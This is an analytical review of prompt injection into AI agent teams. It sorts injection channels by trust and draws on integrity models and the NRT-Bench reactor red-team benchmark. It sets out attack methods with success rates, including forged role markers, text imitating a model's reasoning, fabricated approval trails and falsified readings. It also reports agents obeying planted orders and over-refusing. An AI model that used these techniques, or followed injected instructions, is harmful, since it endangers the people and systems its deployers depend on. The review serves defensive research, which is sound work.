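# Channels for injecting messages into AI agent teams, and how trust in each channel shapes the attacks

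## How agent teams take in messages and how an injection works

A language-model agent is a computer program in which a large language model chooses actions as well as words. The model's output can include structured requests, such as to read a file or send an email, which the surrounding software carries out. An agent team consists of several such agents that divide a job between them. Agents write code, run office workflows and handle customer support, which requires them to read material that other people wrote, such as emails, web pages, manuals and records. Anyone who can write into that material can try to steer the agents through it, which security researchers call prompt injection. An injection's chance of success depends partly on its wording, but also on the channel it arrives through and what the team normally does with text from that channel.

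### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how Codex, OpenAI's agent for software work, runs. Codex assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a note on the current folder and permissions, and the user's request. The model returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, Codex runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times before the model returns a message to the user. Each new prompt contains the previous one in full, so early tool output remains in the prompt unless the conversation grows too long and Codex replaces it with a condensed version.

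He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, put the same kind of loop into symbols. At step $t$ the model works from the context

$$H_t = (s, u, a_{1:t-1}, o_{1:t-1}),$$

where $s$ is the system prompt (the standing instructions), $u$ the user's task, $a_{1:t-1}$ the agent's actions so far and $o_{1:t-1}$ the observations that its tools returned. An adversary who alters a single observation $o_k$ has altered $H_{k+1}$ and every context after it. That takes no access to the model, the system prompt or the user's request.

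In a team, one agent's output becomes another agent's input. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which an orchestrator agent splits a task and hands the parts to sub-agents, which may delegate further. Other teams are modeled on a workplace. For example, MetaGPT and ChatDev, both cited in *Out of Sight, Not Out of Mind* (2026), give agents different stages of software development. In an industrial plant, one agent might watch the instruments while another looks up the procedure and a third proposes what to do. When one agent makes a mistake, the next may correct it or accept it and build on it.

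### One sequence of text

Conventional software takes in different kinds of input through separate interfaces, but an agent keeps them all in one memory (Wang, Li and colleagues, *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, 2026). Before each query to the model, a template joins the system prompt, the user's request and the tool outputs into a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), with markers between them to identify each part. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), only these markers distinguish the parts. The model uses the same mechanism to process a sentence from a fetched email and a sentence from the user.

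The markers do indicate priority. Codex gives each item in its initial prompt a role, and the roles rank from system (highest) through developer and user to assistant. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* likewise describes instructing the model to put some sources above others. But the model learned this ranking from training and instructions, and nothing in its design forces it to follow the ranking.

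Databases can enforce a boundary between commands and other text. If a website pastes whatever a visitor types into a database command, the visitor can type a command of their own and the database will run it. This attack is called SQL injection, after the language the commands are written in. Sending the command and the visitor's text separately prevents it, because the database then can't interpret the text as a command. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that language models have no equivalent protection, because a model only predicts the next token from the tokens so far. In his example, a candidate hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's scoring system to approve it, and the model may act on that line as if the recruiter had written it.

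Markers can fail before the model reads anything. Because they are text, they can be forged, and *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026) describes attacks that do this to make outside content look like a separate turn. Whether the forged markers arrive intact depends on the software that builds the prompt. That software can also give outside content a privileged role without any forgery. Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) raise this problem in *LivePI* about group-chat messages in OpenClaw, an agent program with access to mail, chat and files.

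Even intact, correctly placed markers only partly determine which role a model assigns to text. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trained simple classifiers to identify the role a model assigned to each token from its internal activity. The training text was identical web text wrapped in different markers, so the classifiers could learn only the markers' effect. The researchers then gave gpt-oss-20b a short conversation about gardening that included passages of a model's private reasoning. In this test, the style of those passages mattered more than their markers. They registered as reasoning at 85% on average with correct markers, 83% with no markers, and 85% with everything marked as the user's text.

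That evidence comes from one conversation and one small model, but Ye and colleagues also examined 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data. The success rate rose from 2% where the measured confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. A rewording test suggests that style is a cause of success and not just a correlate. When they rewrote forged reasoning to remove the model's characteristic style but keep the argument, success fell from 61% to 10%. Agents still don't obey everything they read. Plain commands hidden in a web page worked in 0–2% of attempts against most of the models they tested, though in 26% against gpt-oss-20b. Models learn this resistance in training, and a good enough imitation can get past it.

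A rule against taking any instructions from data would not solve the problem, because some data should guide the agent. A team using a maintenance manual, for example, has to follow instructions in it. Wang and colleagues give the examples of configuration files and conditional tasks, where what the agent finds determines what it should do next.

### Direct, indirect and supply-chain injection

The programmer Simon Willison helped establish the term "prompt injection", which he proposed on 12 September 2022 in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022). The day before, Riley Goodside had posted examples in which GPT-3 followed instructions in a text it had been asked to translate, instead of translating it. Willison (2025) later credited the user @himbodhisattva with coining the term earlier, on 13 May 2022. In the 2022 post, Willison hoped for a fix like the one used for databases,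 with separate inputs for instructions and data. By April 2023 he had added a note that this looked "extremely difficult, if not impossible" with then-current models.

In Goodside's examples, the adversary typed straight into the prompt. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) showed that an adversary can inject instructions without touching the application, by putting them on a web page or in an email that the model processes for someone else. The paper called this indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it on several systems, including Bing's GPT-4 chat. It lists four delivery methods: passive (the text waits for retrieval), active (the adversary sends it), user-driven (a user is tricked into pasting it) and hidden. Hiding is a way to disguise the text rather than deliver it, so an adversary can combine it with any of the other three.

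Prompt injection is an attack in which content supplied by an adversary changes what a language model does. It is direct if the content comes in the user's turn, and indirect if it comes in material the agent reads while working. Wang and colleagues add supply-chain injection, where the adversary plants the content in a training dataset or in the document collection an agent retrieves from. A document planted in that collection is also indirect injection, since the agent reads it while working. It is clearer to classify it that way and keep "supply chain" for tampering with the model, its training data or its software components before the team starts work.

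Refusal works less well against indirect injection than against a harmful request from a user. He et al. note that a model can turn down a malicious user's task. When the user's task is legitimate, the agent has to ignore the planted text and still use the data around it.

Researchers measure all this by the attack success rate: the share of attempts, sessions or scenarios in which the adversary reaches a stated goal. The number means little without its unit and its test of success. He and colleagues count complete runs of the agent under attack, and a run counts if the agent carried out the adversary's task. Zhao and colleagues ask for more. They multiply two yes-or-no values,

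$$\text{Success} = A \cdot M,$$

where $A$ is 1 if the planted content affected the run and $M$ is 1 if the adversary's goal came about, so that an unrelated blunder does not count as an attack. With robots the choice matters even more, as Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, explain: a model may agree to a dangerous request that the robot then cannot physically carry out, so counting non-refusals overstates the risk. And an agent that halts at anything suspicious can score a perfect zero while finishing none of its work.

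### One false order, three channels

A channel is a route by which content from outside an agent team reaches it. Each channel is defined by who can write to it and how the team uses what arrives. For example, an adversary who wants a plant's agent team to stop a cooling pump that should keep running could forge a maintenance order and send it through one of several channels, such as an email to the team, a page slipped into the maintenance manual, or a message from another agent.

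The payload is the content that the adversary places in the channel. Here it is the text of the order, which could be identical in all three cases. The persuasion strategy is how the adversary uses the text to win compliance. Zhao and colleagues tested techniques including a fabricated trail of approvals and a harmful item at the end of an ordinary-looking checklist. The adversary's goal here is to stop the pump.

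The email needs very little write access (the ability to put content into a channel, whether or not anyone granted it), since almost anybody can send one. It works if the team obeys senders without checking their identity. Getting a page into the manual is probably harder, but once it is there, the team may follow it as the correct way to do the job. For the third version, the adversary has to control or deceive the other agent, and the agent receiving the order may then assume that the other agent has already checked it. A filter that catches the wording might stop all three, but checking the sender's identity would not stop the manual page, which has no sender.

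LivePI, a benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, makes this separation by defining each attack as a combination of surface (their word for a channel), technique and goal. Seven surfaces, twelve techniques and five goals would give 420 combinations, of which they found 169 feasible. Attacks on the three chat surfaces used a single technique, a direct message to the agent, while attacks on email, local documents and public web posts each used ten others. A difference in success between chat and email could therefore come from the technique, the channel or both.

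Liu and colleagues also distinguish the place where an attack first enters from the places it passes through. If the other agent had picked up the order from the forged manual page, the manual would be the entry point and the agent would be a place the attack passed through. However, the agent that finally stops the pump would still have received the order from a colleague, and a defence at that point has to deal with a colleague's message.

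### Four groups of channels

Sorting channels by what a team normally does with their contents gives four groups.

1. Messages addressed to the team, such as emails, chat posts and orders from people in charge. The team reads them as requests.
2. Material the team looks up, including procedures, manuals, web pages, code repositories and descriptions of tools. It goes there to learn how to do something.
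3. Measurements and logs, from which it works out what is happening.
4. Content from other agents or from stored memory, which it may take as work already done.

The list includes the team's own members and memory because outside content can pass through them and then look like the team's own. Two channels in the same group can deserve different levels of trust, meaning how far the team should obey or believe what arrives through them.

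The groups don't match the technical routes by which content reaches an agent. In LivePI, email arrives as the output of a tool, just as a fetched web page does, even though it is used as a message. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work in a command-line terminal, handles this mismatch by using one set of 15 event types for what the agent perceives and a separate set of terms for where the adversary plants the payload. Some content also fits more than one group, such as a log with a free-text remark that reads like an order.

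Surveys from 2026 use different categories, mostly because they address different questions. Wang and colleagues sort inputs by how far system designers usually trust them, and sort attacks by how the adversary produced the payload (manual or rule-based methods in 23 of 37 papers, automated search in 14). *SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) follows the stages of an agent's processing and lists adversaries and their goals separately. Liu and colleagues sort by the first trust boundary that the adversary breaks. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) sorts 13 types of vulnerability by the part of the agent where they arise: perception, "brain", action or interaction. Each scheme classifies the pump example, with a falsified temperature reading added, differently.

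| Survey | Order by email | Page in the manual | False temperature reading | Order from another agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Untrusted tool output | Partly trusted supply-chain data, if retrieved from a document collection | Untrusted tool output | No input type of its own |
| Dehghantanha | Prompt level, with direct injection | Indexing of documents | No entry for sensors | Multi-agent |
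| Liu and colleagues | Context and memory, if a tool fetches it | Context and memory | Raw sensor signal or world state, depending on what the adversary forged | Multi-agent communication |
| Hossain and colleagues | Perception | Perception or interaction | Interaction | Interaction |

Liu and colleagues divide the third group much more finely. They distinguish three surfaces: text on a sign that a robot's camera reads correctly, interference with the camera's signal, and forgery of the structured picture of the world that the planner uses. They argue that the first two need different defences. But they put long-term memory, retrieved documents and tool outputs together, which is awkward for analysing who can write to a channel, since a manual and an agent's memory usually have different writers.

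Hossain and colleagues' scheme describes components, so one channel can appear in several places. A poisoned web page counts as indirect injection in the perception layer and as webpage poisoning in the interaction layer. They place memory poisoning in the brain layer in their tables but in the interaction layer in their text.

The classification closest to the four groups sorts attacks by source. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) separates attacks that come from users, tool outputs and adversarial agents, and lists shared memory separately from agents' messages. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps*, Google DeepMind researchers instead sort attacks by the part of the agent's cycle they target. Their list includes the human supervisor, who is a target, not a route into the team.

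## What it means to trust a channel

A deployer (the organisation that configures an agent team and puts it to use) might say that the team trusts its maintenance manual, its temperature sensors and the shift supervisor's email account, but "trust" means something different in each case. The team follows the manual's instructions, treats the sensor readings as accurate, and takes orders from the email account because the mail system requires a password. The word covers at least four properties of a channel, and they allow different attacks.

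### Four properties

More people can often write to a channel than its official list of writers shows. MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a report for the US Air Force, examined the Multics operating system. In Multics, anyone who could modify a folder could give themselves or others access to everything inside it, so an administrator who wanted to know who could change a file also had to know who could change the folders above it. Similarly, if a contractor runs the shared drive where a plant keeps its manual, the contractor counts among the people who can change the manual.

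Authentication checks who sent a message, or whether anyone altered it, using something outside the message's text, such as a password or digital signature. It does not show that the sender is right or means well.

A channel's authority is the range of instructions the team will follow from it. Its evidential weight is how far the team believes factual claims that arrive through it. A temperature sensor should have plenty of evidential weight and no authority. Its reading can still lead the team to stop a pump, but only because the team's own rules require a stop at that temperature.

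Write access determines who can attack through a channel, and authentication determines whether the team can tell the channel's writers apart. The other two properties determine what the adversary gains.

| Authority | Evidential weight | Example | What an adversary with write access gains | What authentication changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Maintenance manual | False orders, with false facts to support them | Keeps out writers who cannot pass the check, but not honest mistakes |
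| High | Low | Head office, if the team obeys its orders but checks its claims about the plant | False orders | Keeps out impostors, but not someone who has stolen an account |
| Low | High | Temperature sensor | False beliefs, which may lead the team to a harmful decision of its own | Shows that the reading came from the sensor, not that the sensor measured correctly |
| Low | Low | Public email address | Distraction, overload, and leads that the team must check | Lets the team sort senders and limit how much each can send |

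The table describes how a team treats a channel in practice, which may differ from what the deployer intended. A deployer would put the public email address in the bottom row. But if an agent obeys a line in a stranger's email, the address already had high authority, and the adversary can send false orders through it. Much of indirect prompt injection exploits this gap between intended and actual authority.

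An attacker can do as much damage by giving agents false information as by giving them false orders. To stop the plant's cooling pump, an attacker could forge a low temperature reading so that the team concludes it no longer needs the pump. Training an agent to refuse planted instructions doesn't help, because the reading contains no instruction. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, point out a similar gap in defences that check an agent's actions. A poisoned document can lead an agent to write a misleading summary without taking any forbidden action, so these defences don't stop it.

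### Biba's integrity levels

Military computers of the 1970s already had rules against leaking secrets. Kenneth Biba's 1977 report dealt with improper changes instead. One of his examples is a database of interstate transport routes. Many unimportant programs need to read it, but very few people should be able to change it, because military logistics would depend on it in an emergency. No single secrecy level allows both, so Biba proposed a separate scale of integrity levels.

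His model has subjects (running programs, each acting for a user) and objects (files and other stores of data). Every subject $s$ and object $o$ has an integrity level $il$. Under the strict policy,

$$s \text{ may read } o \text{ only if } il(s) \le il(o),$$

$$s \text{ may modify } o \text{ only if } il(o) \le il(s).$$

A program therefore reads from its own level or above and writes to its own level or below. Suppose information travels from $o_1$ to $o_{n+1}$ through a chain of programs, where each program $s_i$ reads $o_i$ and modifies $o_{i+1}$. At every step

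$$il(o_{i+1}) \le il(s_i) \le il(o_i),$$

so $il(o_{n+1}) \le il(o_1)$. Information can't end up at a higher level than it started from. A stranger's claim can't reach the maintenance manual by passing through several helpful programs on the way.

The strict policy makes a lot of data unreadable. Biba's low-water-mark policy lets a program read anything, but lowers the program's level to match:

$$il'(s) = \min(il(s), il(o)).$$

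Biba's ring policy also lets a program read anything, but it keeps the program's integrity level fixed, so the program is responsible for checking what it reads. An ordinary agent with fixed permissions works much like this.

Narisetty and colleagues apply the low-water-mark rule to agents. An agent that reads untrusted data drops to that data's trust level and can no longer authorise important actions. After reading a stranger's email, it could not stop the pump, however persuasive the email was. But a program can also lock itself out of its own work by reading the wrong file, and it stays locked out until it is restarted. MITRE calls this "rather disagreeable behavior". An agent that reads email all day would drop to the lowest level almost immediately.

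Content's integrity label shows how far its sources can be relied on. A lowered label can be raised again through endorsement, which is a deliberate, checked decision to do so. Some ordinary tasks require endorsement, as when a user asks the agent to read an email and, if it is a meeting request, add it to the calendar, an example from Narisetty and colleagues. Current systems ask the user to approve such steps, but users tire of approving things, and an adversary can try to deceive them.

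Biba's levels also don't separate authority from evidential weight. MITRE treats executing a program as a kind of reading, because the computer reads its instructions from a file, so one level covers both facts and commands. That suits a language model, which reads both in the same way. However, a sensor that the team should believe but never obey needs two labels, one for its facts and one for its commands.

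The proof also assumes that somebody outside the system assigned the levels correctly. Narisetty and colleagues consider this assumption the weak point for agents. Most designs label everything the user types as trusted, but an adversary can trick a user into pasting text from elsewhere. FIDES, a defence that tracks labels on data, treats content as trusted if a developer forgets to label it.

### The confused deputy

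A program can also do harm by using the wrong person's permission. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy tells what he calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. Users of the company's compiler, a program that translates code, could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics, so the staff had given it permission to write in its own system folder, which also contained the billing records. One user named the billing file. The operating system confirmed that the compiler could write there, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

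The compiler had authority from two sources, the user and its folder permission, and its programmers could not specify which applied to each file. Checking file names would not have helped much, because users sometimes had good reasons to name files in other folders. The company added a command for switching between the two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable references that identify a file and grant the right to use it. A user would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and this user would not have had one for the billing file.

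An agent team is also such a deputy. It has the deployer's permission to stop the pump, and it can be told to do so in an email from a stranger who has no permission. Hardy also observes that the code for writing debugging output was correct until someone gave the compiler its folder permission. Similarly, a deployer who gives a team a new tool can make a harmless mailbox dangerous, even though the mailbox hasn't changed.

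The agent's case is harder than the compiler's in one respect, because a language model receives everything in one sequence, whereas the compiler received the user's file name as a separate input. Capabilities limit what the agent can reach, but an agent that properly holds a capability for the pump may still use it at a stranger's suggestion. Preventing that requires controlling which information influences the agent's choice. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk formally define what it means for a program to be free of confused deputy attacks and relate this to integrity of information flow, which Biba's rules protect.

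### The instruction hierarchy

Biba and Hardy both put their limits in the operating system. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, tried to teach a limit to the model itself. The OpenAI researchers ranked messages by source, with the system prompt at the top, then the user's messages, then the model's own outputs, and tool outputs such as web pages at the bottom. (Newer rankings have more levels, such as the developer role in Codex.)

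A model should still follow a low-ranked instruction if it is aligned with the model's job. For example, a car-sales chatbot should speak Spanish if a user asks it to. The model should ignore a misaligned instruction, or refuse if it has no other way to proceed. Misaligned instructions include ones that are merely unrelated to the job.

The researchers trained the model on both aligned and misaligned instructions. For aligned instructions, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts, placed the parts at different ranks, and trained the model to respond as if the whole request had come from the highest rank. For misaligned instructions, they trained the model to answer as if it had not seen them. As a simplification, they treated every instruction from web pages and tools as misaligned, which would be a problem for a team that retrieves its manual through a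 tool.

After this training, GPT-3.5 Turbo's robustness rose by up to 63% on the main tests and by up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of the training data. Stating the ranking in the system prompt without the training worked much less well. But the trained model refused more harmless requests that resembled attacks, and Wallace and colleagues expected powerful attacks to keep working.

The hierarchy assigns authority to a message according to the slot it arrives in. It doesn't verify who sent the message, and it relies on the surrounding software to put each message in the right slot. It also doesn't specify how much the model should believe a message's factual claims. In the paper's main example, a user asks whether the Philadelphia 76ers won a basketball game. The model should ignore a command planted in one web result, but it passes on the score from another. An adversary who planted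 a false score instead of a command would probably have succeeded.

### Fixed permissions and changing reliability

In *SoK: Trust-Authorization Mismatch in LLM Agent Interactions*, Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) look at what happens after a model reads something bad. Conventional systems check a program's identity once and then grant it fixed permissions, assuming it will keep behaving as designed. But an agent's behaviour depends on what it has just read, so it can become less reliable while its permissions stay the same. An agent with permission to read email passes the same permission check whether it is summarising meeting notes or collecting password-reset links.

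They support this with a theorem that no program can decide, for every possible agent, whether that agent will ever break a given set of permissions. Such a program could also solve the halting problem (deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops), which is impossible. The theorem rules out certifying arbitrary agents in advance, but a system can still block a forbidden action when an agent attempts it, because that requires no prediction. The email example is the better argument because the action in it is permitted and only its purpose is wrong.

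Shi and colleagues propose that permission should depend on the agent's current state. They divide its work into belief, intention and permission, and allow an action only if

$$\frac{T_B \times T_I}{R_P} \ge \theta.$$

Here $T_B$ is trust in the agent's beliefs. It combines the model's certainty and consistency with the provenance of its information, which is the record of where the information came from and what it passed through. $T_I$ is trust in the plan, including the tools it uses. $R_P$ is the risk of the action, which is the highest of its scores for confidentiality, irreversibility and reach, and $\theta$ is a threshold. In borderline cases, the system asks a person.

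Shi and colleagues apply the formula to the Doubao AI Phone, whose agent reportedly got users' WeChat and Alipay accounts frozen in December 2025 by tapping the screen at superhuman speed to buy tickets. The users had asked for tickets and the agent had permission to tap, so its actions passed a fixed permission check. Shi and colleagues score belief at 1.0, the tool at 0.9, the tapping pattern at 0.2 and risk at 0.9, which gives a ratio of 0.2, far below their threshold of 1.2. They chose these scores after the event, so the example illustrates the formula without testing it. They also set belief at 1.0 because the request was clear and came from an authenticated user, which treats a check on identity as a reason for confidence about the world.

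### The least-trusted-writer argument

How much authority should a channel have if several people can write to it? A short argument sets an upper limit.

1. Text alone does not reliably show who wrote it.
2. Anyone with write access can write any text.
3. So, without an outside check, a channel deserves no more authority than its least trusted writer.

In symbols, if $W(c)$ is the set of people and programs that can write to channel $c$, and $a(w)$ is the authority that writer $w$ deserves, then the channel's authority should satisfy

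$$A(c) \le \min_{w \in W(c)} a(w).$$

An outside check replaces $W(c)$ with the smaller set of writers who can pass it.

There is good evidence for the first premise, at least for the models researchers have examined. In three of the models that Ye and colleagues tested, text in a user's style registered internally as the user's at 88%, 85% and 79%, even though it was marked as tool output. Even a plain statement that the text came from the user could influence the model. People recognise colleagues by their writing style, but that works best when nobody is trying to imitate them, and language models have made imitation easy. A digital signature is stronger evidence and travels with the message, but it depends on an outside check, because someone has to verify it with software.

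The second premise is true of free text but too strong for narrower channels. A strict format prevents false orders but not false information. For example, if a sensor feed accepts only a number, an attacker can't write "stop the pump" into it but can still enter the wrong number.

Trust in a channel also depends on where that channel ends and another begins. On a web page with reader comments, the owner writes the main text and strangers write the comments. These are two channels only if the team's software keeps them separate and handles them differently. If it pastes the whole page into the prompt, the page is a single channel, and the owner's text deserves no more authority than the comments. MITRE similarly points out that a policy for parts of a file is no use if the system can control access only to the whole file.

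The conclusion also depends on the assumption that a team can't give two messages different authority if it can't tell them apart. It goes by the worst writer instead of the typical one, so every message in a channel gets a stranger's authority even if a manager writes 999 of every 1,000. The reason is that the adversary chooses what to send. Fakes may be one in a thousand of all messages and still be most of the messages that ask the team to stop a running cooling pump. For actions that are easy to undo, a deployer can reasonably go by the average.

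*Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's description of how it wants its model Claude to behave, contains a similar rule. If text in the user's turn claims to come from the deployer or Anthropic, and nothing verifies the claim, Claude should be wary of giving the text more than a user's authority.

A channel with such a limit can still be useful. Anthropic wants Claude to treat instructions in a shared email as information, and to take them into account when working out what the people it serves would want. A user can also tell the team to follow any instructions that arrive in a certain mailbox. Everyone who can write to that mailbox then has authority to instruct the team.

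Trained models now reject most attacks, but that doesn't prove they can tell writers apart. A model can reject a planted command either because it registers that the command came from a web page or because the wording resembles attacks from its training. Only the former would undermine the first premise, and the results of Ye and colleagues point to the latter. Most of their models resisted plain planted commands, but when the command came with forged text that imitated the model's own reasoning, attacks succeeded in 56–70% of attempts across all the models. In a related chat test, absurd justifications worked almost as well as plausible ones (60% against 63%), so the models weren't evaluating the arguments.

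A low success rate can also come from the task. Narisetty and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, in simulated workplaces without any defence. Planted commands succeeded in 58% of cases when the agent worked in the chat program Slack, and in none when it worked with calendars and email. They traced one of the failed attacks and found that the model had read the planted command but continued answering the user's question. They suggest that small models tend to resist when the task is only to read and summarise. The deployer loses this protection when the same agent has to take actions.

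Adversaries who keep trying succeed even more often. In a coding test that Narisetty and colleagues cite, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63.0% with a hundred. Training makes a channel with too much authority less likely to lead to harm on a given day, but it doesn't justify giving the channel that authority. This matters most where adversaries can keep trying and need to succeed only once.

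### Three hard cases

Suppose an adversary steals the manager's password and uses the account to send an order to stop the cooling pump. Authentication succeeds because the mail system checks the password, not who typed it. Shi and colleagues put authenticated users' prompts in their most trusted category, along with the system prompt, so the order would get the highest rating for provenance.

The least-trusted-writer argument covers a stolen password only if the deployer counts everyone who could get hold of it as a writer. Taken literally, that might leave the account with no authority at all, which would make the plant impossible to run. It seems more workable to compare how hard the check is to defeat with how much damage an order could do. For example, the account alone might be enough to reschedule an inspection, but stopping a running pump would also require confirmation by phone.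 The second channel has to have different writers from the first. A confirmation code sent to the manager's mailbox would add nothing, because the thief can read it.

Now suppose an anonymous caller reports smoke in the pump hall, and the report is true. The caller has passed no check and deserves no authority, but a team that therefore ignored the call would make a terrible mistake. The claim still has some evidential weight, and checking it is cheap. If $p$ is the probability that the warning is true, $L$ the loss that a prompt check would prevent and $C$ the cost of checking, then the team should check whenever

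$$pL > C.$$

If a fire would cost 10,000 times as much as sending someone to look, the warning is worth checking even if only one such call in a thousand is true. The authority to send someone comes from the plant's own fire rules, and the caller only supplies a reason to apply them. An adversary can exploit this by making many false calls, each of which forces the plant to send someone and makes the next call less believable.

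When an unverified message asks for caution, a good test is whether the team would take the requested step for anyone who asked. Anthropic allows Claude to follow an unverified request to stop swearing, for example, because Claude would do the same for any user. Similarly, the team would send someone to look for smoke if a message asked it to. It would not stop the cooling pump on the same basis, because that might sound like a safety measure but could be the most dangerous thing the team could do.

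In the last case, no adversary is involved. The manufacturer issues a revised manual with a valid signature, but one page gives the wrong order for closing two valves. The signature shows who signed the manual and that nobody has altered it since, so it protects the mistake too. Biba's model has the same limit. MITRE defines integrity as adherence to a standard, however good or bad the standard is, and leaves a program's own errors to the people who verify it beforehand. Under the strict policy, the faulty page keeps its high integrity level, and programs may copy the error into any file at that level or below.

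The least-trusted-writer argument doesn't help either, because it limits a channel's authority but gives no reason to grant authority up to that limit. If the manual also has high evidential weight, the team may discount readings that contradict it. A pressure gauge could reveal the mistake after the first valve closes, provided the deployer has told the team to halt a signed procedure when instrument readings conflict with it.

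## Four attack channels into a simulated reactor control room

*NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, June 2026) tests what an attacker can do with access to several of a team's channels at once. Five AI operator agents run a simulated nuclear power plant. An attacker sends them messages through four channels and succeeds if the plant becomes unsafe. The researchers work at AIM Intelligence, a South Korean company, and KAERI, the country's atomic energy research institute. NRT-Bench is one of the few benchmarks that keep the team fixed while varying the attacker's channel, but the published results mostly pool the four channels, which limits what they can show about trust in any one of them.

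### The plant and its operators

The senior reactor operator has final command. The reactor operator runs the primary side of the plant, where water carries heat away from the core, and the turbine operator runs the secondary side, where steam drives the turbine. An auxiliary field operator can take only low-impact actions. A safety technical advisor reviews the others' decisions independently. In every run, five copies of the same model fill the five roles.

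The plant itself is a text-based program with 14 process variables, such as coolant pressure and temperature, and 11 subsystems. At each time step, fixed rules update the variables and then recompute six critical safety functions, which are the conditions a reactor has to maintain to stay safe:

- control of the nuclear reaction
- removal of heat from the core
- a working heat sink, to which that heat can go
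- an intact coolant system
- an intact containment building
- control of radioactivity

Each function is intact, degraded or lost. A session ends as soon as the plant loses one, and Lee and colleagues count that session as a breach. All the success rates below are shares of sessions that ended this way. No language model has to judge whether the agents' replies were harmful, which removes a common source of error. The test is also strict, because an attack that talks the team into a serious unauthorised action still counts as a failure if the plant only reaches "degraded".

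Each session runs under one of two conditions. In the first, the plant runs steadily at full power with no alarms. In the second, a small coolant leak begins after 30 time steps, sets off a series of alarms and pushes the plant into an emergency. The team should then switch to an emergency procedure and authorise the injection of cooling water.

### Who can write to the team

| Channel | Attacker's position | What arrives | Closest of the report's four groups |
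|---|---|---|---|
| A | Outsider | Regulatory notices, public inquiries, requests for work | Messages addressed to the team |
| B | Someone posing as a manager or maintenance worker | Internal messages | Messages addressed to the team |
| C | Someone who has compromised a supplier | Vendor advisories, drafts of revised procedures | Material the team looks up |
| D | Someone who controls an auxiliary agent | Output that the operators may consult | Content from other agents |

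The compromised auxiliary agent in channel D is separate from the five operators. The operators talk to each other over an internal message system, and the attacker can't write to that system or pose as an operator on it, so channel D doesn't cover attacks from a compromised operator.

Channel C has a similar restriction. The attacker can send the team a draft procedure, but a fixed rule forbids the agents from changing any procedure document. A false page already in the approved manual would be a different and probably stronger attack, because the team would have no reason to treat it as a proposal.

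None of the four channels carries measurements. The attacker can't alter the state of the plant, so the agents always receive true readings and can compare a message's claims with them. The attacker can try to persuade an operator to silence an alarm, but that requires an agent to agree. The benchmark doesn't test sensor falsification, which needs nobody's agreement. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (2026), a paper about AI agents in electricity grids, identifies the same gap in a wider set of studies, including NRT-Bench, none of which corrupts the evidence that both the agent and its safety check rely on.

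Every message has a signature field, which the software can check against the channel's list of accepted signatures. The attacker doesn't know any valid signatures at first but may try to forge one. This check is one of the benchmark's optional guardrails, so it was apparently off in half of the test settings.

### What the team may do

A fixed table assigns every action that could change the plant to a class. In symbols,

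$$\mathcal{L} = f(\text{type of action},\ \text{class of the target system},\ \text{plant mode}),$$

where the mode is normal, abnormal or emergency. The classes run from L1 (monitoring and reporting) to L5, plus DENY for actions that the software always refuses. These are some of the entries:

| Action | Normal | Abnormal | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor adjustment to a safety system | L2 | L3 | L4 |
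| Major adjustment to a safety system | L3 | L4 | L4 |
| Major adjustment to another system | L2 | L3 | L4 |
| Override of the safety advisor's veto | L5 | L5 | L5 |
| Bypass of a safety system | DENY | DENY | DENY |
| Change to a procedure document | DENY | DENY | DENY |

Low-impact actions take effect immediately. Higher-impact actions need approval from a simulated human supervisor, which is a set of rules, not a person or a language model. The agents don't choose an action's impact level, so an attacker gains nothing by persuading an operator to describe a major adjustment as routine.

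The formula has no term for the channel, so opening a valve gets the same class whether an operator chose to do it after reading the gauges or did it because a stranger asked. The table therefore limits how much harm the team can do, but it does not solve Hardy's confused-deputy problem.

Nine optional guardrails add further checks:

- a policy on which operator may take which class of action
- a second person's agreement for high-class actions
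- a veto channel for the safety advisor
- the signature check
- a requirement to cite a procedure
- mandatory disclosure when someone escalates a request as urgent
- a lock on protected alarms and safety bypasses
- a limit on messages per sender
- a lock on procedure documents

A tenth setting turns on all nine guardrails. Lee and colleagues tested only that setting and one with all nine off, so their results can't show what the signature check or any other single guardrail contributes.

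The safety advisor has four modes: absent, advice only, a veto that the senior operator can override with a documented reason, and a veto that nobody can override. The experiments used the first two.

### Two ways of running the attacks

A session lasts up to ten turns. In each turn, the attacker (here the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash) sends one message and then receives a summary of its effects. The summary shows whether a guardrail blocked the message, which agents reacted, a short excerpt of their messages, the plant's mode, the number of active alarms and whether any safety function was disturbed. Lee and colleagues call this the black-box setting, but it gives the attacker more information than an outsider would normally have. For example, someone who sends a public inquiry to a power station would not normally learn the number of active alarms.

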